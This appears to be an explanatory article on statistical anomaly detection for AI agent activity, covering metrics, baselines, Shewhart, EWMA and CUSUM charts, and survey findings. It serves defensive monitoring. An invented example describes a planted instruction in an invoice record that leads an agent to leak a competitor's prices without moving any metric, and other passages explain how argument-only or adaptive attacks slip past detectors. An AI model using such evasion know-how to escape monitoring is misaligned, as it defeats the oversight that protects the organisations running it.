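# Statistical anomaly detection for AI agent behaviour: metrics, thresholds, false alarms and combined signals

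## What anomaly detection does with agent activity

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that depart from normal behaviour. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, factories to spot failing machines, and security teams to spot intruders in computer networks. Organisations that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own by calling other software) can apply it to the records of what those agents do. The aim is to find the small share of activity that people should review, since there is far more than they could read.

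*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) traces the study of outliers back to the nineteenth century. In the 1920s the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart, which plots a measurement from a production line against limits computed from the line's past variation. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that applied a similar idea to people. A system built on her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new log entry with the matching profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports whatever does not fit. A separate set of rules covers known misuse.

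Most of Denning's design still makes sense when the user is replaced with an agent. It is harder to say whether the statistics work as well on agents, because few people have looked. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and places nine of them under anomaly detection. It classes eight of the nine as model-based, including several that use a language model as the judge, one as a hybrid, and none as mainly statistical. Most test results for the statistical methods come from factories and computer networks.

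### Agents, sessions and traces

An agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) that can use outside tools and plans its own steps. It works in a loop, writing out what to do next, doing it and reading the result. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding errors in agent runs, calls these three parts the thought, the action and the observation. Many actions are tool calls, which are requests to an outside program, such as a search, a file read or a database query. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action. The trace is the record of a session's messages, tool calls, results, times and identities.

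What a trace contains depends on how the recording was set up. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as in development, list the fields for agents, including the agent's name and version, an identifier for the conversation, the model, the number of tokens (fragments of words) in and out, and the type of any error. The text of the messages and the agent's instructions are opt-in, so a trace leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. Wang and colleagues found that most logging tools keep inputs, outputs and times, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Without a record of the permissions, a reviewer can see that an agent opened a payroll file but not whether it was allowed to.

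In this short invented trace, an accounts agent has to find out whether the company has paid invoice 4471 from a supplier, Northgate, and tell Northgate the answer.

| Time | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | database query | invoices, no. 4471 | 1 row, 2 KB |
| 09:00:09 | file read | Northgate contract | 180 KB |
| 09:00:15 | database query | payments, no. 4471 | error: timeout |
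| 09:00:21 | database query | payments, no. 4471 | 1 row, 2 KB |
| 09:00:30 | send email | Northgate's accounts office | sent, 1 KB |

A metric is a number computed from traces. This trace gives five tool calls, three distinct tools, a failure rate of 20%, 184 KB read, 1 KB sent out, one outside destination and an average gap of 6.5 seconds between calls. Adding up an agent's traces over an hour gives rates, such as tool calls per hour.

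### From metrics to alerts

Suppose the company runs 500 agents, each handling 200 sessions a day, for a total of 100,000. Ten of those sessions are harmful, meaning that an outsider has hijacked the agent or the agent has done damage on its own. One of the agents averages 200 tool calls an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread around the average) of 20.

The average of 200 calls an hour and the standard deviation of 20 form a baseline, a description of normal behaviour to compare new activity against. The detector gives each new reading an anomaly score, which rises as activity departs from the baseline. The simplest score is the number of standard deviations from the average, so an hour with 230 calls scores 1.5 and an hour with 280 scores 4. If the company sets its threshold at 3, only the hour with 280 calls raises an alert.

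An alert is a single score above its threshold. An incident is a group of alerts that reviewers judge to have one cause. For example, a broken database might make forty agents repeat their queries and set off forty alerts. Triage is the first review of an alert, and it ends in dismissal or an investigation. Normal behaviour changes over time as teams give their agents new work or replace the underlying model. This gradual change is called drift, whether or not it is harmful, and it makes an old baseline steadily less useful.

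Some detectors output a label instead of a score. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that labels each execution path "normal" or "abnormal". It collects tool calls at the gateway between agent and tools, so it needs no access to the agent's internal workings. Chandola and colleagues point out that scores let an analyst move the cutoff or read just the top of a ranked list, whereas the number of alerts from a labelling method can be changed only by adjusting the method's parameters.

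### How it differs from fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule, such as "alert whenever an agent emails a contract outside the company", needs no baseline, so it works from the first day. The person who gets the alert also knows exactly why it went off. But a rule covers only behaviour that somebody thought of in advance.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless and harmful sessions. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several classifiers on recorded sessions, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.975 on the main benchmark. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers can therefore do very well when new attacks look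 like old ones. But Chandola and colleagues note that labelled examples of every kind of bad behaviour are hard to get, and that new kinds keep appearing for which there are no examples.

A classifier can also learn patterns that don't carry over to new tasks. Zavrak trained one on only tool names, response lengths and a scrambled code for the arguments. It scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.640 when the test used only new tasks, probably because much of what it had learned was which tools go with which task.

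Anomaly detectors need only examples of normal sessions, or no labels at all if normal sessions far outnumber the rest. Chandola and colleagues warn of many false alarms where that assumption fails. Because the detectors don't need examples of attacks, they may detect ones that nobody has seen before. But they measure only how much a session differs from normal, which is a poor indicator of harm. Denning's model already combined profiles with rules, and an organisation can run all three methods side by side.

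### Unusual is one thing, harmful another

On the last day of the quarter, the finance department asks the 200-call agent to check a year's worth of invoices. It makes 400 calls in an hour, ten standard deviations above its average. Any sensible threshold will produce an alert even though nothing is wrong.

An attack can change one argument in the trace for invoice 4471 without changing any of the metrics computed from it. Somebody plants a line of text in the invoice record, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. The agent then opens the contract of Northgate's competitor instead of Northgate's own and puts the competitor's prices in the email, so the company leaks one supplier's confidential prices to another. The session still has five calls, three tools, one failure and one familiar destination, and it still reads about 184 KB if the two contracts are about the same length.

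Zavrak's results suggest that this second problem is serious for agents. The benchmark sessions ran over the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools, and the attacks mostly changed the content of calls but not their number or order. A classifier given only the outline of each session reached an AUROC of 0.640, while the same type of classifier given the arguments and results reached 0.917. Attacks that altered only an argument were the hardest to find. In one test run, the classifier with access to content detected 37% of 57 such sessions, compared with 87% of 527 sessions where the attacker altered both arguments and results. Swapping one file path for another changes the text so little that the change can fall within normal variation.

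These classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, so a detector trained only on normal activity would presumably do worse. The figures need some caution because they come from a single author and a research benchmark, and because all the attacked sessions ran on one language model while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the content-reading classifier may have partly learned to recognise that one model's style. If so, 0.917 overstates how well it detects attacks, but the outline-only result would still be poor.

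Attackers can make detection harder by adapting so that their activity looks normal. Chandola and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies into three kinds, and the sorting matters because a method built for one kind can be blind to another.

A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from all the others. If one of the company's sessions contacts sixty outside destinations and the others contact one or two each, the session with sixty is a point anomaly. This is the simplest kind of anomaly, and as of 2009 most research had focused on it.

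A contextual anomaly is behaviour that is normal in one context but unusual in another. The survey's example is a shopper who spends $1,000 every Christmas week and then spends the same amount in July. Similarly, reading salary records is routine for a payroll agent but unusual for a customer service agent. To detect these anomalies, someone must first decide which attributes define the context (the agent's role, the hour, the type of task) and which describe the behaviour. These methods are difficult to use when the context isn't easy to define.

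In a collective anomaly, a group of related events is unusual although each event could look normal on its own. An agent that searches the customer database, compresses a file and uploads it somewhere has made three ordinary calls, but in that order they look a lot like theft. *TrajAD* describes less dramatic cases, in which agents fall into endless loops or take redundant steps that are each plausible alone. The agent in the invoice trace sends the payments query twice, which is a harmless retry after a timeout, but two hundred attempts would be a loop.

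Collective anomalies can occur only where observations are related. The calls in a trace are related by their order, so agent activity can contain point, contextual and collective anomalies. A limit on calls per hour will catch an agent stuck in a rapid loop, but it will miss a theft that takes fewer calls than the limit allows.

The boundaries between the kinds of anomaly are not firm. The hour with 400 calls is a point anomaly when compared with all of that agent's hours, but it may not be an anomaly when compared only with hours at other quarter-ends.

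### Counting hits and false alarms

To judge a detector, people run it on sessions that they have already sorted into harmful and harmless. Take an invented test with 1,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert: 80 of 100, or 80%. Other names for it are sensitivity and recall.
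- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be harmful sessions: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

The true-positive and false-positive rates each use one column of the table, while precision uses both. Precision therefore falls when the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, falls. In the company with 500 agents, the base rate is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. In Zavrak's main benchmark, 3,797 of 4,402 sessions were attacks, a base rate of 86%. Precision measured on such a benchmark does not indicate what precision the company would get.

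The word "sensitivity" causes confusion here because many monitoring products use it for the setting that controls the threshold. Turning this setting up generally lowers the threshold, so more sessions trigger alerts, both harmful and harmless. The true-positive rate can only be measured with a test like the one in the table, so a sensitivity setting of 90 does not mean that the product catches 90% of harmful sessions.

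For a metric that the detector reads every hour, the average run length is often a more convenient measure. It is the mean number of readings before an alarm, either when nothing has changed or after a specified change. Suppose the detector on the 200-call agent has an average run length of 240 readings when nothing has changed, and of 4 once the agent's true average has risen to 230 calls. The company can then expect a false alarm from that agent about every ten days, and can expect to learn of the rise about four hours after it happens.

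## Choosing the metrics and building the baseline

The baseline of 200 calls an hour covers one metric for one agent. A company with 500 agents has to decide which metrics to compute, over what stretch of activity, and whose behaviour to compare them with. These choices limit what any detector can find.

### Five families of metrics

| Family | Examples | Trouble it can show | Harmless events that also move it |
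|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | calls, tokens, bytes read or sent | endless loops, bulk copying of data | quarter-end work, larger files |
| Variety | first use of a tool, first contact with a destination | data sent to a stranger, a hijacked agent looking around | a new supplier, a newly installed tool |
| Outcome | errors, refusals, retries, hand-offs to a person | broken tools, attempts to open forbidden files | an outage elsewhere, an expired password |
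| Timing | gaps between calls, time per call, hour of day | stalled tools, a person using the agent's credentials | a slow network, a user at lunch |
| Order | which action follows which | opening secret files and then sending email | a new type of task, a retry after an error |

Volume is the easiest to measure. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests initial alert levels of five times the session average for tokens and three times the normal rate for tool calls. For the 200-call agent, three times the normal rate is 600 calls an hour, or 20 standard deviations above average. A limit that high mainly catches runaway loops, which is reasonable for a page about controlling costs.

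Variety metrics can catch thefts too small to affect volume if the data goes somewhere new. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a separate baseline for each person and each machine identity. It alerts on pairs that never occurred during its learning period, such as a dataset with a new reader or a job with a new outside destination. New tools are probably less informative than new destinations. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that three tools made up over 80% of calls by Claude and 95% by Codex. Many coding agents also have a shell, which runs any command they type, so they can do something new without using a new tool.

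Errors are harder to interpret because agents make so many in ordinary work. When agents built on Google's Gemma models attempted programming tasks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), their file-editing tool failed 37% to 78% of the time and their shell 31% to 40%. The agents also diagnosed and retried failed calls, so a burst of errors raises volume too. Access denials may be a better sign of misuse, and one rule in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* flags five within ten minutes.

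Timing is difficult to use mainly because a few slow calls dominate the averages. In *TraceLab*'s Claude data, calls lasting over a minute made up 4.9% of tool calls but 92% of total tool time. One extra slow call can therefore change an hour's average a lot, and the median or the share of calls over a minute would be steadier. Session length is also a poor measure of work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spent far more time idle than executing in a day of activity from three deployed applications.

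A simple order metric counts pairs of consecutive calls, such as a database query followed by an email. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found that agents typically start by inspecting things and later shift towards changing them. A session that starts with changes would be unusual by that standard, though it could be a short task with nothing to look up.

The right metrics depend on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outbound email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and commands executed and code commits for a coding agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds tool choice and how often the agent hands work to people, because response times and error rates alone don't reveal changes in how an agent makes decisions.

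### Choosing the unit

The same metric can be computed for a single call, a session, an hour, everything one agent does in a day, or the whole fleet of agents. Short units are better for detecting sudden events, and long units are better for slow ones.

Suppose an agent handles 200 sessions a day, and each sends out 1 KB on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 KB. If the sessions are independent, the daily total averages 200 KB with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √200, or about 7 KB. Stealing 10 KB in one session raises that session's output by 20 standard deviations but the daily total by only 1.4. Stealing 0.2 KB in every session raises each session's output by 0.4 standard deviations, too little to notice, but the extra 40 KB raises the daily total by 5.7.

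Fleet-wide totals can reveal an attack spread thinly across many agents, or a shared fault such as a broken database. The detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* connects events over time for one person or machine but not across several, so it could miss such an attack.

The available logs limit the choice of unit. Wang and colleagues distinguish logs of individual calls from logs that tie the calls to a run, and only the second type supports session metrics. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) studies four Microsoft 365 services. Three log each call to the model, while the coding service logs tool use and other events, with token counts that accumulate over the session. Comparing those totals with another service's per-call counts would show a huge but meaningless difference.

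Platforms also define "session" differently. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform where a session is a long conversation that can contain several tasks. A company with logs like these should split them by task before computing session metrics, or a long conversation will make an agent look unusually busy.

### Choosing whom to compare with

An agent's own past behaviour usually gives the narrowest baseline, so it can reveal small changes. But if the agent has copied customer records to the wrong place since its first day, the copying will look normal against that baseline. Comparing the agent with others that do the same task would expose the problem. However, peer comparison can miss a bad update to all the agents, because the whole group changes together.

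Using both comparisons can explain some alerts. If the other finance agents were just as busy when the 200-call agent made 400 calls, quarter-end work is the likely cause.

Security teams can also compare an agent's activity with that of the user it works for. An agent that opens payroll files for someone who never handles payroll is worth checking. But Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that an agent may legitimately reach systems that its user doesn't touch directly. The comparison also requires logs that separate the agent's actions from the user's, which many organisations don't have. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* mentions a survey, commissioned by the security company Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.

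Behaviour alone may not identify who or what was acting. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, tested a detector on "behavioural twins", an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections but contacted different remote services. Any rule that ignored which service they contacted had to flag both or neither. A baseline therefore needs a reliable record of which agent acted and for whom.

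### How pooling hides anomalies

Pooling all the agents into one baseline provides plenty of data quickly, but differences between tasks then count as normal variation.

Take the 200-call agent, with its standard deviation of 20, and a customer service agent that averages 40 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 10. With equal numbers of hours from each, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled data is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between the means:

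σ² = (20² + 10²)/2 + (200 − 40)²/4 = 250 + 6,400 = 6,650

The pooled average is 120 and the pooled standard deviation is about 82. Nearly all of that spread comes from the gap between the two jobs.

| Event | Score on the agent's own baseline | Score on the pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First agent makes 280 calls | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| First agent stops completely | −10.0 | −1.5 |
| Customer service agent makes 200 calls | 16.0 | 1.0 |

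With a threshold of 3 in either direction, the pooled baseline misses all three events. AWS likewise states in its containment guidance that generic thresholds across different types of agent produce either false alarms or missed detections.

In a pooled baseline, the largest group can also outweigh the others. The three applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* ran 141,376 search sessions, 35,037 coding sessions and 2,386 sessions of a general-purpose agent in one day. If a company pooled these sessions, 79% of the baseline data would come from the search agent.

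Splitting the data too finely, however, leaves too few readings for each baseline. A separate baseline for every hour of the week needs 168 averages, and four weeks of data gives four readings for each. A standard deviation estimated from four readings is typically off by about 40%. Treating all weekdays alike gives 20 readings for each weekday hour and reduces the error to about 16%. So it makes sense to separate tasks and times that really differ and combine the rest.

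### Collecting the sample

Two of the AWS pages recommend collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds. The cost guidance warns that detectors with too little history produce false positives, which make people lose confidence in the whole system. Neither page supports the figure with test results, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb.

The sample should cover whole weeks, so that each day of the week appears equally often. Whether the hour of the day matters depends on what starts the work. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, tasks started by users followed the working day, while tasks started by agents, 35.8% of the total, were spread more evenly. A company could keep a separate baseline for each hour for tasks started by users, and a single baseline for tasks started by agents.

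Four weeks may still miss a quarter-end, and rare events cause particular problems for variety metrics. Suppose each of the 500 agents has ten harmless destinations and contacts each one at random, once every 90 days on average. The chance that a given destination doesn't appear in 28 days is e^(−28/90), or about 73%. About 3,660 of the 5,000 agent–destination pairs would therefore be missing from the baseline, and the company would start with about 41 false "new destination" alerts a day. It would avoid some of these alerts by checking whether other agents with the same task already use the destination.

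The baseline should also record the agent's version and model. AWS recommends updating it on a rolling basis after launch.

### New agents with no history

A new agent can borrow a baseline from agents that do the same task, then rely more on its own data as that builds up. A standard way to mix the two is a weighted average:

estimated average = (n × own average + k × peer average)/(n + k)

Here n is the number of hours observed so far, and k is the hour-to-hour variance within one agent divided by the variance between agents' averages. If the hourly standard deviation is 20 and the agents' averages have a standard deviation of 10, then k = 400/100 = 4. A new agent that averages 230 calls an hour over its first four hours, among peers that average 200, gets an estimate of 215. After 36 hours at the same rate, the estimate is 227. These hours need to cover different times of day, or the estimate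 will reflect only part of the agent's daily pattern.

In the first hour, the new agent has no readings, so the best guess is the peer average of 200. The standard deviation should be √(20² + 10²), about 22, because the agent may be busier or quieter than its peers.

Some agents never build up a history. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Investigators may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent caused it, especially if another program created that agent for a single job. Such agents need a baseline built for the task or the template that creates them. If an agent has neither peers nor a template, the main options are fixed rules and test runs until it has some data.

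### Bad data already in the sample

If an agent misbehaves during the collection period, the baseline includes the misbehaviour. Suppose the 200-call agent spends 32 of the 672 hours in a four-week sample stuck in a loop, making about 600 calls an hour. The average rises only to 219, but the standard deviation goes from 20 to about 87. An hour with 280 calls, which used to score 4, now scores 0.7.

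The median (the middle value) and the median absolute deviation (the middle value of the distances from the median) resist this kind of damage. Multiplying the deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In this example, assuming the normal hours follow one, the median is about 201 and the adjusted deviation about 21, so the hour with 280 calls scores 3.7, close to its original 4. Both statistics still work with a large minority of bad readings, but they fail once about half are bad.

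Medians don't protect lists of known tools and destinations, because a single bad session can add an entry. If an attacker's server receives a file during the learning period, it joins the list and never counts as new again. The company can reduce this risk by checking the list against approved suppliers, or by requiring a destination to appear in several unrelated sessions before accepting it.

Before using the sample, somebody should remove known outages and incidents and look through the most extreme readings that remain. Automatically deleting every extreme reading would also remove the real quarter-end peaks and make the baseline too narrow.

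### Why human habits don't carry over

Security teams have long built baselines for people, whose habits are fairly regular. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, argues that these habits are a poor guide to agents. He notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and generate a lot of activity.

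*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the median gap between requests is nearly zero in agent sessions, compared with 2 to 5 seconds when people are typing. A limit based on how fast a person works would therefore raise false alarms constantly. Working hours are still somewhat useful as a metric, because the tasks that users start follow the working day. Activity at 3 am is unusual for an agent that normally works only when its user asks. High volume is also worth measuring if it is compared with the agent's own normal rate.

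Some people argue that an agent built for one narrow job should be easier to profile than a person. People are irregular too. A healthcare security leader quoted by Help Net Security described authorised users who log in several times over three months and then stay away for up to a year. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents the same task repeatedly and measured how similar the runs were. Similarity in the choice and order of tools averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical runs.

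But the arguments the agents passed to those tools scored only 0.69, and they were 28% less consistent with vague instructions than with structured ones. This matters for security because the attack on invoice 4471 changed only an argument. Yagubyan also repeated identical requests, while real agents receive different ones, so variation in real use is probably greater. The claim seems right for the tools and routines of an agent with a narrow, clearly specified job, but it is much weaker for the content of calls and for general assistants whose users can ask for almost anything. None of these studies directly compared detectors on people and agents.

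### What security teams report

In November 2026 Abnormal AI, a security company that sells behavioural detection, published a survey about baselines. IT Brew reports that it covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to the company's announcement, 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty doing so, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, describes the 46% as "unable" to establish safe baselines, which is a stronger claim than the respondents made about themselves.

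About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task. That leaves only around 15% in between, which is strange for a rating scale and may mean that people understood the question differently. Other answers are also hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% called behavioural baselining mostly or fully operational, and 72% told Abnormal AI that they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet only about half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

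The 72% figure only weakly supports the claim that agents are easier to profile. Non-human identities include accounts that run the same backup every night, which are far more predictable than most agents. The respondents were also judging their own work, and the survey came from a company that benefits if customers worry about agent baselines. The survey is good evidence that security teams disagree about how well they are doing, but it doesn't measure how well any baseline works.

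Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that part of the problem is that companies lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends finding all of them and giving each an owner who defines its normal behaviour.

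## Detecting a change in one metric

The detector tests whether new readings differ from the baseline by more than ordinary variation. Some methods test each reading separately. Others accumulate evidence across readings, which makes them worse at detecting a single spike but much faster at detecting a small, lasting change.

In the formulas below, μ (mu) is the baseline average and σ (sigma) is the baseline standard deviation. For the 200-call agent, μ = 200 and σ = 20.

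### Scoring a single reading

For a reading x, the simple anomaly score used so far is called the z-score:

z = (x − μ)/σ

If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% have a z-score above 3 and another 0.13% have one below −3. Those percentages hold only if the average is stable and the baseline has enough data to estimate the standard deviation well. The z-score suits large, sudden changes in a metric with plenty of clean history.

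The robust z-score replaces both statistics with the ones that resist bad data:

robust z = (x − median)/(1.48 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation. This version suits a baseline that hasn't been fully cleaned, like the one that contained 32 hours of looping. On clean bell-curve data, however, it needs about 2.7 times as many readings as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well. If more than half the readings are identical, as when an agent contacts exactly one outside destination in most sessions, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined.

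The robust z-score can also raise more false alarms than the ordinary one when the normal data are lopsided. Suppose the gaps between an agent's calls follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. An ordinary z-score limit of 3 flags 1.8% of normal gaps, while a robust limit of 3 flags 5.9%, because the median and MAD mostly describe the short gaps. Taking logarithms of times and file sizes before scoring them often helps.

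### Limits for counts

Tool calls, errors and access denials are counts, and the usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution. It describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is m, the probability of exactly n events is

P(n) = e^(−m) × mⁿ/n!

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the mean alone determines the limit. With a mean of 200 calls an hour, the standard deviation is √200, or about 14, and the upper three-sigma limit is 200 + 3 × √200, or about 242.

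Agents' calls are rarely independent. One request sets off a chain of calls, and a failed call sets off retries, so the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows (overdispersion). The 200-call agent has a true standard deviation of 20, so the limit of 242 is only 2.1 standard deviations above its average. About 1.7% of its normal hours exceed that limit, compared with the intended 0.13%, which means a false alarm every 59 hours instead of every 740. If all 500 agents behaved like this one, the company would get about 200 false alarms a day instead of 16.

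The negative binomial distribution fixes this with a second parameter, r, which controls how bursty the counts are:

variance = m + m²/r

A smaller r means burstier counts, and a very large r gives the Poisson distribution again. The variance of the agent's counts is 20², or 400, so r = 200. The limit exceeded in 0.13% of normal hours is then about 264, slightly higher than the 260 from a bell curve, because the negative binomial has a longer upper tail.

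The ratio of the variance of the baseline counts to their mean helps to choose between the two models. A ratio near 1 supports the Poisson model, and the 200-call agent's ratio of 2 rules it out. The baseline hours should be of the same kind, because mixing busy and quiet hours also raises the variance. The ratio can be well below 1 when an agent runs the same schedule every hour, and a Poisson limit would then be too wide.

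The three-sigma formula also works poorly for small counts. Suppose an agent averages one access denial every ten hours, or 0.1 an hour. The formula gives a limit of 1.05, so two or more denials in an hour raise an alert. That happens in 0.47% of normal hours, while three or more denials happen in only 0.015%. No whole-number limit gives the 0.13% expected from three sigma under a normal distribution, so it's better to choose the limit directly from the Poisson probabilities.

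A longer window also helps with rare events. *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026), from the monitoring company Dynatrace, recommends counting events such as failed logins once an hour over the previous 60 minutes. If they are counted every minute, a short burst of legitimate retries can raise an alert, and an attack spread over the hour can go unnoticed. The advice is plausible, but the page gives no test results for it.

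### The Shewhart chart and average run length

The usual limits on a Shewhart chart are μ ± 3σ, equivalent to a z-score threshold of 3 in both directions. For the 200-call agent, they are 140 and 260. In the standard version, the limits are calculated from a period of normal operation and then stay fixed. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, discussed below, also considers limits that change with recent data.

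The average run length counts readings up to and including the first alarm. If the readings are independent and each has the same probability p of crossing a limit, then

average run length = 1/p

When nothing has changed, p is 0.0027, so the average run length is 370 readings, or about 15 days of hourly data. If the agent's true average rises to 220, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average. The probability of crossing it is then about 0.023, and the average run length falls to 44 hours.

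Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. On an unchanged process, half of all Shewhart charts give their first false alarm within about 256 readings, and one in ten does so within 39. *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations* (Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti, 2011) therefore reports medians and percentiles as well as averages. A false alarm on the second day is weak evidence that the limit is wrong.

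A 44-hour wait to detect a 10% rise may be too long. Factories sometimes add rules to the chart, such as raising an alarm when several readings in a row fall on the same side of the average. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these rules speed up detection but make false alarms much more frequent. The chapter instead recommends methods that include past readings in each calculation.

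### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average in which older readings count for less:

EWMA today = λ × new reading + (1 − λ) × previous EWMA

"Today" means the latest reading, whatever the interval. The first reading has no previous EWMA, so μ is used instead. The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest reading gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. With λ = 1, the method uses only the latest reading, which makes it a Shewhart chart.

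Averaging smooths out random variation, so the limits can be much closer to μ. After the first few readings they settle at

μ ± L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets the rate of false alarms. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits for the 200-call agent are about 180.4 and 219.6. A lasting rise to 220 brings the EWMA close to the upper limit, and ordinary variation soon carries it over. The average run length after such a rise is about 10 hours, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart.

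A single spike has less effect. One hour with 280 calls moves the EWMA from 200 to 216, which is still inside the limits, although the same hour has a z-score of 4. A larger λ makes the EWMA react more strongly to spikes but makes it less sensitive to small shifts. The EWMA suits moderate, lasting changes and is easy to explain to a reviewer as the agent's recent average.

### The cumulative sum

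The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up how far readings exceed the average. It subtracts an allowance k each time and never goes below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

The CUSUM raises an alarm when its sum reaches a threshold h. A second sum, with −z in place of z, detects falls. Using both sums makes the CUSUM two-sided, which matters for agents because a stalled agent makes too few calls.

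Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula subtracts the allowance k and resets the sum at zero. Without the allowance, random deviations would make the sum wander further from zero even when nothing had changed. Subtracting k pulls the sum down during normal operation. Resetting it at zero discards old evidence of normality, so a week of low activity doesn't delay detection of a later increase.

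The best k is half the shift that the company wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. For a rise of one standard deviation, or 20 calls an hour, k is 0.5. A common choice for h is 5.

Suppose the agent makes exactly 220 calls every hour. Each reading has a z-score of 1, so it adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum, which reaches 5 after ten hours. The Shewhart chart would never raise an alarm, because 220 is below its limit of 260.

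Real readings vary. In this invented series, the agent's true average rises to about 220 at the start of hour 4:

| Hour | Calls | z | z − k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 214 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 198 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 226 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 212 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 238 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 206 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 230 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
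| 9 | 218 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 224 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 208 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 232 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes in hour 12, although no reading exceeded 238. The sum was last at zero in hour 3, so the best estimate is that the change began in hour 4, and a reviewer can start reading the traces there. The estimated new average is μ + kσ plus σ times the final sum divided by the hours since the last zero. Here that is 200 + 10 + 20 × 5.2/9, or about 222 calls an hour.

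Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM when nothing has changed:

average run length ≈ (e^b − b − 1)/(2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives about 938 readings between false alarms. The two-sided version detects changes in both directions, so its false alarms come twice as often, about every 469 readings (the exact figure is 465). Raising h by 1 makes the time between false alarms about 2.7 times as long but delays detection of a one-sigma shift by only about two readings.

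The CUSUM also works on rare counts. For a Poisson metric, the readings enter the sum directly and k depends on the normal average m₀ and the raised average m₁ that the company wants to detect:

k = (m₁ − m₀)/(ln m₁ − ln m₀)

The value of k for detecting a rise in access denials from 0.1 to 0.4 an hour is about 0.22. Each hour with one denial then adds 0.78 to the sum, and each hour without one subtracts 0.22. If the agent gets a denial in hours 1, 3 and 5, the sum reaches 1.9, although no hour contains more than one denial. Bourazas points out that only certain false-alarm rates are possible because the counts are whole numbers.

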